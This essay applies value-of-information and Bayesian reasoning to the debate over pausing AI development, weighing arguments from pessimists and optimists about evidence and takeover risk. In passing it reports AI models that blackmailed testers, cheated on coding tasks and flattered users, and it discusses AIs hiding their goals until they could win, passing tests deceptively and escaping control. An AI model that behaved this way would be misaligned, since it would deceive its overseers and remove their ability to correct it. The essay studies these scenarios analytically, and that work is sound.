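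So far the only question has been whether resuming is safe or dangerous. Decision analysts often ask instead how good or bad an option would be, and describe their uncertainty about the answer with a bell curve. Robert Schlaifer derived a formula for the value of information in this setting in 1959, and Raiffa and Schlaifer, in *Applied Statistical Decision Theory*, treated the problem at length two years later. Let d be the gap between the expected value of the risky option and the value of the safe one, measured in standard deviations, σ. Then

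value of perfect information = σ[φ(d) − d·Φ(−d)]

where φ(d) is the height of the standard bell curve at d and Φ(−d) is the share of the curve that lies more than d standard deviations below its center. For a study whose result has a correlation of ρ with the truth, replace σ with ρσ and d with d/ρ. The weaker the study, the further away the threshold effectively is.

*The Relationship Between Perfect and Imperfect Information in a Two-Action Risk-Sensitive Problem* (Bickel, 2008) applies the formula to an oil company that expects a well to earn $10 million, with a standard deviation of $20 million. Perfect information about the well would be worth almost $4 million. A seismic survey whose results have a correlation of 0.5 with the well's earnings is worth 21% as much, or $0.84 million, which is less than its $2 million cost. A manager might mistakenly value the survey at half as much as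 perfect information and conclude that it just pays for itself.

The survey is worth less than half as much as perfect information here, because d is 0.5. It would be worth exactly half only if the company were indifferent about drilling. If the standard deviation were only $10 million, d would be 1 and the survey would be worth about 5% as much as perfect information. At d = 2 it would be worth about 0.04% as much. The value never reaches zero, because there is always a tiny chance of an extraordinary reading, but in practice a company that confident should skip the survey.

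In this formula, a study's value falls for two reasons as a person becomes more certain and moves further from the threshold. Learning the truth is worth less to her, and an ordinary study provides a smaller share of that value.

### How likely is it that any evidence will be enough?

A person who updates by Bayes' rule can also work out in advance how likely she is to change her mind, because her expected posterior must equal her prior. If she expects research to raise her estimate of the risk on average, she should raise it now. Mathematicians call a quantity with this property a martingale.

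Suppose an optimist's risk estimate p is below her threshold p*, and let q be the chance that evidence ever raises it to p*. If she stops updating once it reaches p*, her average posterior is at least q × p*, because her estimate can't be below zero in the other cases. That average must equal p, so q is at most p/p*. The same argument applies to a pessimist's probability that resuming is safe, which must rise from 1 − p to 1 − p*. The pessimist's chance of ever reaching the threshold is therefore at most (1 − p)/(1 − p*).

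If the threshold for pausing is a 10% chance of catastrophe, a pessimist who is 99% sure of catastrophe can assign at most a 1.1% chance to ever favoring resuming. At 90%, the limit is 11%. An optimist at 1% can assign at most a 10% chance to ever favoring a pause, and at 0.1% the limit is 1%. These limits hold however much research is done and however good it is. A pessimist therefore contradicts herself if she says she is 99% sure of catastrophe but that a good research program has a fair chance of persuading her to resume.

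Pruss (2023), a philosopher, discusses a case that seems to break the rule. A cable guy is equally likely to come in the morning or the afternoon. Once part of the morning has passed without him, the customer has ruled out some of the morning and none of the afternoon, so her probability for the afternoon rises above 50%. She can be sure in advance that it will rise, but not that it will rise far. If he is equally likely to come at any moment between 8 a.m. and 4 p.m., her probability reaches 75% at 10:40, provided he hasn't come by then. The chance of that is two-thirds, which is exactly 50% divided by 75%.

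Carlsmith (2023), in *Predictable updating about AI risk*, uses the same limit to warn people who are relaxed about AI. A person should never think it more than 50% likely that her probability of something will ever double, or more than 10% likely that it will rise tenfold. Carlsmith had noticed that many people became much more worried each time a better model came out, though they could have predicted that better models were coming. He adds that a person can sometimes predict which way her probability will move. For example, a person at 5% might think there is an 80% chance that the next models will take her to 6% and a 20% chance that they will take her to 1%. She will probably become more worried, but the average is still 5%.

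Someone who gathers evidence to sway a decision can reach the limit. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2009) describes a judge who thinks a defendant is 30% likely to be guilty and convicts at 50% or more. The prosecutor must report everything he finds, but he chooses which investigation to run. He gets the most convictions from one that implicates every guilty defendant and three in seven innocent ones. When it implicates a defendant, the judge's probability of guilt rises to exactly 50%, so she convicts. This happens 60% of the time, which is 30% divided by 50%, even though she knows he chose the investigation to win convictions.

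The judge is no better off, since she reaches the right verdict 70% of the time, as she would by acquitting everyone. An AI company could do something similar to a regulator who puts the risk at 50% and will agree to resume only if it is 10% or lower. It could design a safety test that passes every safe system and one dangerous system in nine. The regulator would then agree to resume 56% of the time, compared with 50% if she learned the truth, and the test would be worth nothing to her. A finding that changes a decision therefore isn't always valuable, and it matters who designs the research.

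The limits also apply only to a person's expectations about herself. According to *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2019), when two people have different priors, each expects better evidence to bring the other closer to her own view. Suppose a pessimist at 99% and an optimist at 1% await the result of the 90% study. The pessimist expects an alarming result, so she expects the optimist to move, on average, from 1% to about 7%. The optimist expects the pessimist to fall, on average, from 99% to about 93%. Both may be eager for the research to begin, although the result is sure not to change either person's own choice.

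### Doubting one's own argument

People who are 99.9% sure of something as complicated as an AI catastrophe have usually followed an argument to get there, and the argument could be wrong. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, analyze this problem for very small risks. If a report calculates that the chance of a disaster is one in a billion, that is the chance given that the report's reasoning is sound. Writing X for the disaster and A for a sound argument, the full probability is

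P(X) = P(X|A)·P(A) + P(X|not A)·P(not A)

Suppose there is one chance in a thousand that the report contains a serious flaw, and one chance in a thousand of disaster if it does. The probability of disaster is then just over one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of such a flaw.

Mistakes of this kind do happen. One safety analysis for the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, a particle accelerator in New York State, put the risk of destroying the Earth at less than two in a billion per year. The argument had about thirty steps. Ord and his coauthors point out that if each step had one chance in 10,000 of being wrong, the whole argument would have about a 0.3% chance of failing. Two researchers noticed a real flaw only after the accelerator had been running for five years. The analysis had treated the Earth's survival as evidence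 of safety, but if the Earth had been destroyed, nobody would be around to observe it. The corrected estimate of the risk was even lower than the original.

Ord and colleagues note that the same doubt lowers extremely high estimates. Suppose a pessimist's argument implies a 99.9% risk. She is 90% sure that the argument is sound, and would put the risk at 20% if it isn't. Her overall estimate is then 0.9 × 99.9% + 0.1 × 20%, or about 92%. The likelihood ratio needed to bring her down to a 10% threshold drops from 8,991 to about 102.

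That is a large reduction, but it still leaves her far outside the window where the 90% study could change her decision. To get inside it, her trust in her argument would have to fall below about 38%. Research could also examine the argument itself. If it showed conclusively that the argument was flawed, her estimate of the risk would fall to 20%. She would still want to stay paused, but the 90% study would now be worth 0.54 to her, and one reassuring result from it would persuade her to resume. The two findings together could therefore change her decision, though neither could alone.

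The same exercise makes a much bigger difference for an optimist. If her argument implies a risk of 0.1%, and she gives it the same 90% trust and the same 20% fallback, her overall risk estimate is about 2.1%. The alarming ratio she needs falls from 111 to about 5, so the 90% study can now change her mind. With a threshold as low as 10%, an optimist needs much less self-doubt than a pessimist before research can change her decision.

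The pessimist can reply that she has more than one argument. As Ord and his coauthors say, independent arguments leave less room for error, because all of them would have to fail. If she has two, each with a 10% chance of being flawed and each enough to imply a 99.9% risk, the chance that both are flawed is only 1%. Her overall risk climbs back to 99.1%, and the ratio needed to change her decision rises to about 990. This works only if the arguments are independent. If both assume, for example, that developers will get just one chance to align a superintelligent system, a mistake in that assumption would defeat both, and the second argument would add very little.

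## Why do strong pessimists expect no finding to be enough?

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI argue that superintelligence built with methods and understanding like today's would kill everyone. They assume that developers will get only one chance. They think today's training methods almost never give an AI goals that people could survive, so their prior probability of catastrophe is very high. They also think tests on today's models reveal little about the first system able to overpower people, so they give any reassuring result a likelihood ratio close to 1. A person can hold either belief without the other, and critics attack the two in different ways.

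### Why their prior is so high

Developers create an AI through an automated process that adjusts hundreds of billions or even trillions of numbers, called weights, until the system behaves well in training. They do not write its goals into it line by line. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which contains MIRI's draft treaty, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) point out that nobody can say with certainty why an AI made a particular choice, or adjust its weights by hand to give it a particular goal.

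Yudkowsky and Soares compare training to evolution. Nobody could easily have predicted that natural selection would produce people who love ice cream or peacocks with enormous tails. They think developers likewise can't predict what an AI will want once it has more power, and that its preferences are "vanishingly unlikely to be aligned with our own".

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), the founders of the AI company Mechanize, reject this comparison in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. They argue that natural selection can change only genes, which hold little information compared with a brain and nothing that an animal learns during its life. Training changes every connection in an AI's network directly, so they think it is more like a person's upbringing. Someone who grows up where everybody thinks it immoral to lend money at interest will very probably think so too. S.K., in *Mechanize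 Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom*, a line-by-line response, objects that people have often been taught to condemn extramarital sex and have practiced it anyway. Barnett and his coauthors do show that evolution is a poor guide to how training works. But upbringing is also an analogy, and it can't show that an AI would keep its trained values after becoming far more capable than its trainers.

Other critics agree that the danger is serious but don't accept that it is nearly certain. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine*, a post by a critic who finds an AI takeover plausible, disputes Yudkowsky's figure of more than 98%. A review in Lawfare lists three questions the book leaves open: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds a superhuman system.

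Suppose a catastrophe requires a bad answer to all three questions, and the answers are independent. A person who puts the risk at 99% must then be about 99.7% sure of each bad answer. If she is only 90% sure of each, her risk is 73%, and if she is 50% sure, it is 12.5%. A pessimist could reply that the answers are not independent, since an AI too clever to align may also be too clever to defeat. If the threshold for pausing is a 10% risk, people at all three risk levels would stay paused, but the person at 12.5% is so close to the threshold that even a weak reassuring finding could change her choice.

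### The first critical try

Yudkowsky and Soares divide AI development into a time before any AI could kill everyone and a time after one could. Developers can test their methods only in the first period, but the methods have to work in the second, when a failure would leave nobody alive to learn from it. *A Closer Look at Before and After*, part of their book's online resources, illustrates this with a co-worker called Bob. Someone considering making Bob dictator of the country might first try him out as mock dictator of a town. Bob behaves well, but he knows that the townspeople can still beat him up and deny him the job, so his good behavior is little evidence of what he would do with an army.

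*High-level hopes for AI alignment*, on the blog Cold Takes, describes two reasons why good results might not carry over. One is the "King Lear problem". Lear saw how his daughters behaved while he had power, and had to judge from that how they would treat him once they had it. The other is the "lab mice problem", which is that today's systems may be safe only because they lack abilities that future systems will have. Finding no sign of deception in a model too weak to deceive anyone is like studying mice to learn about human psychology.

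Researchers could try to trick an AI into believing that it has a real chance to take over, and then see what it does. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that an AI dumb enough to fall for the trick is not the AI that matters. Researchers could also try to read the AI's thoughts and work out how it would think if it had the chance. That requires a theory of how its mind changes as it becomes more capable, and nobody can test the theory in advance on an AI that really could take over. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that engineers sometimes succeed on the first attempt, as some designers of space probes have, but only with strong theories and a solid understanding of what they are building, and they think AI researchers have neither.

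Barnett and colleagues doubt that there is a sharp line between the time before AI could take over and the time after. They point out that Microsoft is hard to shut down but can't take over the world, and they expect AI systems to pass through many such intermediate levels of power. At each level, developers could notice and fix problems. They say this has already worked for OpenAI, whose models became far more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5 because the company released them, saw what went wrong and patched it.

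An alignment researcher made a more detailed version of this argument in the discussion of *A non-review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* on the forum LessWrong. Between being a mock dictator and a real one, Bob will work as an intern, then as a manager, and then perhaps run a real town and a province. For the pessimists to be right, he must hide his intentions perfectly at every stage while still making mistakes in everything else. An AI would also have to care enough about the success of later models to wait for them. The researcher expects developers to see many failures of growing size, so if humanity fails, it will have had many chances to succeed and failed each time.

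Others in the discussion replied that small steps do not remove the gap. Developers might fix every scheme they catch and still miss one brief thought in which an AI decides not to consider a takeover because it can't win yet. One participant compared today's tests to a football team's training and a takeover to game day. The researcher answered that there is no single game day, because models are already in use and their responsibilities keep growing.

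Another participant accepted the gap but asked why it should matter so much, since a machine built in America usually works in Australia. Whether an alignment method works on an AI that could take over depends on how much that AI resembles the ones researchers have tested, and the existence of a gap doesn't settle that. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face supports the researcher's prediction that failures will be visible before they are fatal. It is weaker evidence about a patient AI that hides its goals, because such an AI would not have broken in and got caught.

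### Why good results add up slowly

Strong pessimists think reassuring results from today's models are weak evidence, because a model that will later prove dangerous may behave well now. Suppose the chance of a reassuring result is 0.9 if alignment will hold in a system able to overpower people, and 0.6 if it will not. The likelihood ratio is then 0.9/0.6, or 1.5. For someone 99% sure that alignment will fail, the result lowers the odds of failure from 99:1 to 66:1, which leaves them 98.5% sure.

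If the tests are independent, their likelihood ratios multiply, so ten reassuring results have a combined ratio of about 58 and lower her probability that alignment will fail from 99% to 63%. Seventeen would lower it to just below a threshold of 10%. But if alignment will fail, ten tests would all be reassuring only 0.6% of the time. Since she is 99% sure it will fail, she sees less than a 1% chance of getting ten reassuring results.

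The tests are probably not independent. If an AI behaves well because it can't win yet, it will behave well in every test that leaves it unable to win. Suppose half of the dangerous cases are hidden in this way, and each test in those cases is reassuring 90% of the time, the same rate as if alignment would hold. In the other half, each test is reassuring only 30% of the time. The average across dangerous cases is still 60%, so the first reassuring result is exactly as strong evidence as before, but later ones are much weaker evidence.

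| Reassuring results in a row | Risk if the tests are independent | Risk if half of the dangerous cases are hidden from every test |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99% | 99% |
| 1 | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| 5 | 92.9% | 98.0% |
| 10 | 63% | 98.0% |
| 17 | 9% | 98.0% |

After about five results, she has ruled out nearly all the dangerous cases that the tests can detect. More tests of the same kind can't distinguish the hidden cases that remain from success, so the combined likelihood ratio can never exceed one divided by the hidden share, a limit of 2 here. No number of these results could bring her from 99% to 10% unless the hidden share were less than one in 891.

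People with less extreme priors can tolerate a much larger blind spot. Someone who starts at 20% can still fall below a 10% threshold if the hidden share is less than 44%. The person at 12.5%, who treated each of the three open questions as a coin flip, needs only one reassuring result, which takes her to 8.7%. Even if she and the pessimist agree about how bad the tests are, the result that leads her to resume moves the pessimist by only half a percentage point.

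If a pessimist worries mainly about a blind spot that behavioral tests share, she would learn almost nothing from a thousand more of them, but she could learn a great deal from one method that exposes the cases those tests miss. This is why much of the debate is about interpretability, the study of what happens inside an AI.

### Can anyone show that a dangerous model is safe?

Test results usually reach a decision maker as part of a safety case, a structured argument from evidence that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Under one popular proposal for pacing, a company would have to convince outside auditors with such a case before deploying a model, and halt development if the auditors were not convinced.

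The AI Futures Project opposes relying on safety cases to pace AI development. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, argues that nobody yet knows, "even in theory", how to show convincingly that a dangerously capable model is safe. Auditors would therefore have to make unprincipled judgments about complicated and controversial arguments while companies pressed them to approve. Westover expects companies to keep taking dangerous risks, but "with a stamp of approval".

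He also imagines giving auditors a magic box that always shows whether deploying a model would cause direct harm. He thinks it would still be a mistake to halt only when the box showed harm. Thieves could steal a company's algorithms even if it never deployed a dangerous model. Companies would also have a reason to keep their models off tasks where they might misbehave, which would leave the public less aware of what AI can do. A driver heading towards a cliff should not plan to brake at the edge, however well she can see it, because the brakes may be worse than she thinks.

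Westover does claim to know that continuing at full speed is unsafe, and cites the Hugging Face incident and companies' poor security as sufficient evidence. It is reasonable to expect safety to be harder to establish than danger, though some readers may find it suspicious that evidence can establish only danger. A single break-in shows that a system can do harm, while a safety case has to cover everything the system might do, including in situations nobody has tested.

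Westover's argument doesn't require a high prior. Someone with a 20% prior who accepted it would also conclude that, for now, no finding about a dangerously capable model could justify building it, because no strong reassuring finding is attainable. That person's view may become middling once researchers have better methods. Westover proposes slowing down immediately through simple rules, such as a six-month wait before companies can use a new model for AI research, and developing a science of risk assessment in the meantime.

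Others are less pessimistic about safety cases. Google DeepMind has published one for the risk that a model schemes against its developers, and the UK's AI Security Institute treats them as a workable basis for decisions. Neither shows that anyone can write a sound one for a system able to overpower its auditors. Even Westover's colleagues don't reject judgment calls altogether. Amodei wants the government to be able to block the training or release of models that pose an unacceptable risk. Lifland expects such decisions to be contested, but he agrees because he trusts companies even less to weigh risks to the public. He wants to prevent the development of AI that could end humanity until people know "with high confidence" how to build it safely.

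### What would have to happen before a ban could end

MIRI's pessimism has led it to put policy, communications and technical governance ahead of technical alignment research, according to its 2024 communications strategy. It aims to persuade the major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide, because it believes nothing less will prevent disaster.

Yet the shutdown has an exit. Scher and colleagues intend the draft treaty to last until AI development is no longer catastrophically dangerous. They leave the details open, but suggest that the conditions for lifting the restrictions may include:

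- an alignment research field that has successfully solved problems for years
- an established consensus that methods for aligning superintelligence work
- strong controls on misuse and on the spread of dangerous systems
- a single AI project that the whole world monitors and that proceeds cautiously.

Governments might also want to deal with unemployment and the concentration of power before they end a pause. Like the last two conditions on the list, these concern institutions, so no alignment result could satisfy them by itself.

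The authors want to prepare for a halt of decades because nobody knows how hard alignment is. They think a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially but might not be enough, and that governments could always end a long halt early. They also call a 10% risk of extinction unacceptable, so their threshold must be lower than the 10% used here. If it were 1%, someone who puts the risk at 99% would need evidence with a likelihood ratio of 9,801, instead of 891, to reach it.

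The treaty would limit the kind of evidence researchers could collect. It would ban training any new model with more than 10^24 calculations, slightly below the scale of many near-frontier models in 2025. Researchers could still study existing models and train smaller ones, but all of the alignment field's successes would come from systems too weak to take over, which Yudkowsky and Soares consider weak evidence. To satisfy them, researchers would have to show that they understand why their methods work and can predict when those methods will fail.

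Yudkowsky and Soares use a story to show how high this standard is. Before Newton's time, aliens offer humanity great wealth for completing an interstellar delivery, but will destroy the Earth if the delivery fails. Scientists then discover Newton's laws, which make superb predictions in a thousand areas, and ask for permission to launch. The only signs of trouble are small anomalies, such as a slight drift in Mercury's orbit that the laws can't explain. But the laws break down near the speed of light, so the delivery would fail. A regulator would have to refuse permission because of the drift in Mercury's orbit, despite all the scientists' evidence.

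Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that a real regulator would manage this, which is part of why they want the world to "back off from the problem entirely" instead of trusting an international project to get it right. Their view conflicts with the draft treaty's conditions. In the story, the scientists had a long record of success and presumably a consensus, so they would have met the two conditions about research, and the launch would still have killed everyone. But the story works because it was built around a case where the theory was wrong. Many theories have held up in conditions far from those in which scientists first tested them, and a regulator who refused every launch with an unexplained anomaly would almost never approve one.

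Still, the pair do not want to wait forever. In *Can a monitoring regime last forever?*, one of the book's online resources, they write that humanity's descendants should be free to explore the stars. They hope that people can one day become intelligent enough to solve the problem, perhaps through genetic or other enhancement. So they hold that researchers can't produce a sufficient finding soon, not that no finding could ever be enough.

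AI systems might speed this up by doing alignment research. Scher and colleagues concede that this might work if companies were much more careful than they are now, but they would not count on it. Early systems might be too weak to solve the problem, and stronger ones might be too dangerous to trust with it. The trust problem would largely go away if an AI made a discovery that researchers could check for themselves, but not if it merely reported that its successor is safe.

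### Can any evidence prove the pessimists wrong?

Barnett and colleagues think the pessimists have protected their theory from evidence. Millions of people use AI every day and rarely if ever catch it plotting to kill everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a chatbot's friendliness is weak evidence, since its makers trained it to seem friendly. Barnett and his coauthors answer that one could raise the same doubt about a coworker who brings cookies to the office. He might be planning to poison everyone, but nobody should take that idea seriously without specific evidence of a plot. They conclude that a theory that makes predictions only about future superintelligence is "functionally unfalsifiable".

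S.K. answers that no existing model could survive without people or take over, so it would gain nothing by trying. The comparison with the colleague also leaves out the prior. People trust him because they know a great deal about human beings, very few of whom poison their co-workers. Nobody has comparable experience of superintelligent AI. If the pessimists' theory and its rivals both predict that today's models will not try to kill everyone, then the fact that they haven't tried is not evidence for or against the pessimists' theory.

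*Thoughts on likelihood of existential risks*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, largely accepts that the pessimists' claims are unfalsifiable but says they could still be true. Its writer thinks that much of the disagreement comes from people's priors. People who expect technology to become safe through trial and error ask the pessimists to prove danger, while those who think building something more powerful than humanity is obviously dangerous ask the optimists to prove safety. The writer leans towards optimism because of the evidence from current models, but would like the safety community to make claims that people can check.

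Pessimists are more open to challenge from evidence when they cite it themselves. Yudkowsky and Soares list cases of models that blackmailed people in tests, cheated on coding tasks and flattered users excessively, and they say these cases look just like what their theory predicts. Barnett and colleagues respond that these behaviors are very human, and so better evidence that AI has humanlike drives. Whoever is right, bad behavior can raise a person's estimate of the risk only if good behavior lowers it. In the example above, an alarming result has probability 0.4 if alignment will fail and 0.1 if it will hold. Such a result multiplies the odds of failure by 4 and raises a person's estimate from 99% to about 99.7%, while a reassuring result lowers it to 98.5%. Pessimists can consistently give alarming results more weight, since they are rarer, but they must still give reassuring results some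 weight.

Some pessimists have named evidence that would make them less pessimistic. In the discussion of *A non-review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the alignment researcher asked what findings from current AI might change the other side's expectations. One participant wanted models to pass almost all the safety tests within their abilities, which would mean almost never lying in their written reasoning, deleting a user's code or contributing to a psychosis. The participant would also accept a complete explanation of how GPT-2 Small, a language model from 2019, works, but added that this "probably wouldn't change my all-things-considered view", because harder problems would remain. In other words, it would lower the estimate of the risk without changing the decision.

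Another participant warned against even demanding near-zero failure, because researchers who try to reduce failures will feel that they are making progress when they may only be removing the ones they can see. Because of this shared blind spot, a full explanation of a small model is the more useful of the two proposals. A model that passes every test might have hidden its goals, but researchers who could explain everything in a model would know whether it had hidden goals. However, as the writer on the Effective Altruism Forum notes, that is a very high bar, and a pessimist could still say that future systems will be different.

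S.K. says more directly what would defeat the theory: superintelligence being impossible, researchers finding a way to align it by testing weaker systems, or alignment transferring easily from weaker systems to stronger ones. Researchers could study transfer now by checking whether methods developed on one generation of models still work on the next. Each success would be modest evidence, for the reasons already given, but a failure would be a clear warning.

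In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (August 2026), Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues propose a method that might show whether a pessimist, or anybody else, really knows what would change her mind. A decision maker would write down why she thinks she understands the decision well enough to make it. She would then have to show that she can explain the argument, reason with it, make predictions from it, challenge it and revise it. She would also list what she doesn't understand and whether it matters. Others would check whether the argument is consistent, how it connects to evidence, and whether its simplifications are close enough to the truth. One obvious simplification to check would be the sharp line between before and after.

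Barrett and colleagues tried the method on a fictional robot maker that wants to use an AI coding agent and on the argument of Yudkowsky and Soares, and they report that it could be applied to both. When uncertainty is low, direct measurements can serve as evidence, but when it is very high, people have to rely on theoretical arguments and connect them to facts. This makes the pessimists' reliance on theory less strange, though not more likely to be right. The researchers designed tests for the decision maker but have not yet given them to anyone, so nobody knows whether a person at 99% could pass the part about revising her view.

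## Why do strong optimists see nothing for a pause to find?

A strong optimist already wants AI development to continue, so only an alarming finding could change her choice. Some optimists expect no such finding because they think the risk is tiny. Others accept that the risk is real but think people learn to make AI safe by building it, or that waiting does more harm than research could prevent.

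### A risk already below the threshold

Decker (2026) writes in *Three Points About AI Safety* that AI has "no realistic path" to killing everyone for at least the next three years. He argues that an AI that caused a catastrophe would not survive it, because the world has nowhere near enough robots to run without people. He also doubts that capabilities will suddenly explode, since each new model has needed far more computing power than the last. Mechanize, the company whose founders wrote *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, sponsored the post, though Decker says this did not influence his views.

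The point about robots applies only to an AI that wants to survive. Decker himself names two dangers that don't require robots, though he thinks both are unlikely. One is hacking that convinces the great powers they are under attack, and the other is people using AI to make biological weapons. Better algorithms get more capability out of the same chips, which weakens the point about computing power. Three years is also a short horizon for a decision about systems that companies may build later.

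During a debate about pausing, the AI researcher Nora Belrose gave a more technical reason for optimism in *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* (2023). Most children grow up sharing their culture's values even though their parents can't see inside their brains, while developers can read and adjust every connection in an AI's network. Belrose argues that this access makes gradient descent, the standard training method, almost impossible to trick. It adjusts each connection in whatever direction improves the AI's results, and a secret plan to kill people doesn't improve them, so training would almost surely weaken the plan.

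In the discussion below the essay, one reader objected that such a plan could grow out of skills that do improve results, since training rewards long-term planning and a very good planner might conclude that murder was useful. Belrose held that developers clearly can steer an AI's behavior in training, that the open question is whether the behavior carries over to new situations, and that language models suggest it does. S.K., who defends the pessimists, said that easy transfer from weaker systems to stronger ones would defeat their theory. So both sides think it matters whether trained behavior carries over, but they disagree about what can be learned about this from today's models.

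### What certainty would be worth to an optimist

A risk below the threshold does not make learning worthless. Perfect information is worth p × L to an optimist, because it spares her a loss of L that has probability p. How large that is compared with the gain from success, G, depends on her threshold:

| Threshold | Where it comes from | L as a multiple of G | Value of perfect information at a 1% risk |
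|---|---|---|---|
| 97.1% | Bostrom, 1,400 years of life | 0.03 | 0.03% of G |
| 33.3% | Bostrom, 20 extra years of life | 2 | 2% of G |
| 10% | the running example | 9 | 9% of G |
| 4.9% | Jones, γ = 2 | 19 | 19% of G |
| 1.9% | Jones, γ = 3 | 52 | 52% of G |

People in the first row have almost nothing to learn. For them L is 40 years of life, so perfect information is worth 1% of 40, or 0.4 years, to the average person. About 170,000 people die each day, or roughly 0.75% of the world's population a year, and each person who dies during a pause loses an expected 1,386 years (99% of 1,400). A year's pause therefore loses an average of about 10.4 years per person, or about 9.4 after counting the extra year that survivors live before the launch. On these numbers, which assume that AI would cure aging as soon as it arrived, it makes sense to wait at most about two weeks to learn the truth for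 certain.

Someone who includes a billion years of future generations in the calculation should be willing to wait up to 10 million years to resolve the same 1% risk, provided that the answer would let people avoid the catastrophe and still reach that future. If other dangers have a 0.1% chance of ending humanity each year, the limit falls to about ten years, which is still long enough for a lot of research.

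An optimist at 1% who says there is nothing to find therefore needs a further belief. She might have a very high threshold, or she might think that any evidence researchers could gather would be weak. (A risk far below 1% would also do. Superforecasters, people with strong records of prediction, have given estimates under 1%.)

If the threshold for a pause is 10%, someone at 1% needs an alarming finding with a likelihood ratio of 11 to reach it. Optimists often expect a much lower ratio, because they think people raise alarms about safe systems too. OpenAI at first held back GPT-2 in 2019 for fear of misuse. That language model looks harmless today, and Decker predicts that a pause over current models will look just as silly. Belrose doesn't count jailbreaks, the tricks that get a model to produce harmful answers, as evidence of misalignment, since a person who sincerely wants to help can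 also be manipulated. Decker also argues that companies will ignore warnings from campaigners who would oppose AI however safe it was. If people would sound an alarm in 95% of dangerous cases and 60% of safe ones, the likelihood ratio is about 1.6, and an alarm raises the optimist's estimate from 1% to about 1.6%.

This is the reverse of the pessimists' complaint about safety tests, and it has a different remedy. An optimist should look for tests that almost never raise a false alarm, even if they miss most dangers. Suppose a test catches only 30% of dangerous cases but wrongly flags 1% of safe ones. An alarm from it has a likelihood ratio of 30 and raises her probability of catastrophe from 1% to 23%, well past her threshold for pausing. With the values used earlier (success worth 1, catastrophe −9), the test is worth about 0.017 to her. The study that is right 90% of the time is worth nothing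 to her, because so many of its alarms would be false.

Some tests may well be able to raise an optimist's estimate of the risk enough to change her decision. For example, catching a model in a sustained, deliberate attempt to deceive its developers would be surprising if the model were safe. So an optimist who would support a pause at around 10% risk can't call research useless just because she thinks the risk is low. She has to argue that a pause would add little to what researchers would learn without one.

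### Learning by building

Engineers rarely get a complex system right the first time. They build it, watch it fail, correct it and try again. Belrose objected to a pause mainly because it would break this loop. Under a pause in 2023, researchers would have had to test their ideas on models no stronger than GPT-4, which Belrose thought developers could already align "pretty well".

Belrose compared a pause to the years before GPT-3 came out in 2020, when alignment researchers had nothing resembling a general intelligence to study and worked on theory, philosophical argument and toy experiments. MIRI led the theoretical work and later admitted that its efforts had failed. The computer scientist Stuart Russell proposed AI that would learn what people want by interacting with them, but by 2023 many researchers considered his program mostly irrelevant to modern systems. Belrose expected a pause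 to bring back those conditions, and plausible but false ideas to become orthodoxy because nobody could run the experiments that would refute them.

The comparison is only partly fair. Researchers before 2020 had no powerful models to study, whereas a pause would stop companies from building stronger models but leave the existing ones available. If it began now, researchers could still study systems far more capable than GPT-4. MIRI's failure is also weak evidence about how hard alignment is, because MIRI would have failed too if the problem were very hard.

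Events since 2023 partly support Belrose. If governments had frozen AI at the level of GPT-4, the Hugging Face break-in would not have happened, and nobody could have learned from it. Much of the current case for slowing down rests on evidence that people got by building AI. But Belrose also wrote that it was hard to imagine how GPT-4 could be much more aligned than it already was, and that alignment research was keeping up with capabilities. The break-in counts against this view because it showed that more capable models can fail in ways that GPT-4 was too weak to fail.

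The argument also depends on gradual progress. Belrose thought almost all of the catastrophic risk came from sudden jumps in capability, after which a new AI would be smarter than the people and the older AIs checking it. If progress was gradual, as the essay expected, developers could use well-tested models to help align the next ones. If automated AI research makes progress too fast to control, as the signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* fear, this method will stop working when developers need it most, and Belrose's reasoning will support slowing down.

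Later optimists have made the same argument with newer examples. In 2025 the founders of Mechanize attributed OpenAI's growing control over its models to releasing and patching them. Decker argued in 2026 that companies can lower the risk by spending more on monitoring during training, or by waiting when something looks dangerous, but that only a company with a lead and some market power can do either. He would rather companies kept their lead until they needed it.

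### What a pause adds to the research

Safety research continues with or without a pause. A reader of Belrose's essay suggested training a model to betray people in a game, then measuring how much further training it takes to remove the habit. Researchers can run experiments like this on existing models, and the results could alarm an optimist. But those results would arrive without a pause, so they don't count as a benefit of pausing. The only information a pause adds is what researchers would learn in time to act on with a pause and would not learn otherwise.

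An optimist can therefore value alignment research highly and still see no value in a pause. Suppose she puts the risk at 5% and her threshold is 10%. The study that is right 90% of the time is worth 0.31 to her. Suppose also that researchers can do it that well only on the stronger models that continued scaling would bring, and that there is an 80% chance of getting the result while people can still stop. Continuing is then worth about 0.25 to her. A pause ensures that the result comes in time, but the older models allow only an 80% accurate study, which is worth 0.17. Pausing leaves her 0.08 worse off, before counting anything lost through delay.

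If the chance of getting the result in time were below about 55%, the pause would be the better way to learn. Her case depends on how often warnings come early enough and on how much researchers can learn from a new model that they can't learn from an old one. Neither is easy to measure. Pessimists would especially object to the second assumption, because they think the next model is almost as poor a guide to superintelligence as the last one.

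Some people who would welcome a worldwide pause also think that research is most productive late. *Against SURA* (Alexander, 2026) criticizes "Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness", the idea that safety-minded companies should stop alone and immediately. Alexander would prefer a global pause, ideally for decades. If the race continues anyway, he wants the leading companies to use up whatever lead they have, perhaps two months or six, at the last possible moment, to study alignment with AIs on the brink of superintelligence. He had already concluded in *Pause For Thought*, a summary of the 2023 pause debate published on his blog Astral Codex Ten, that an immediate six-month pause would bring a real benefit but waste much of it.

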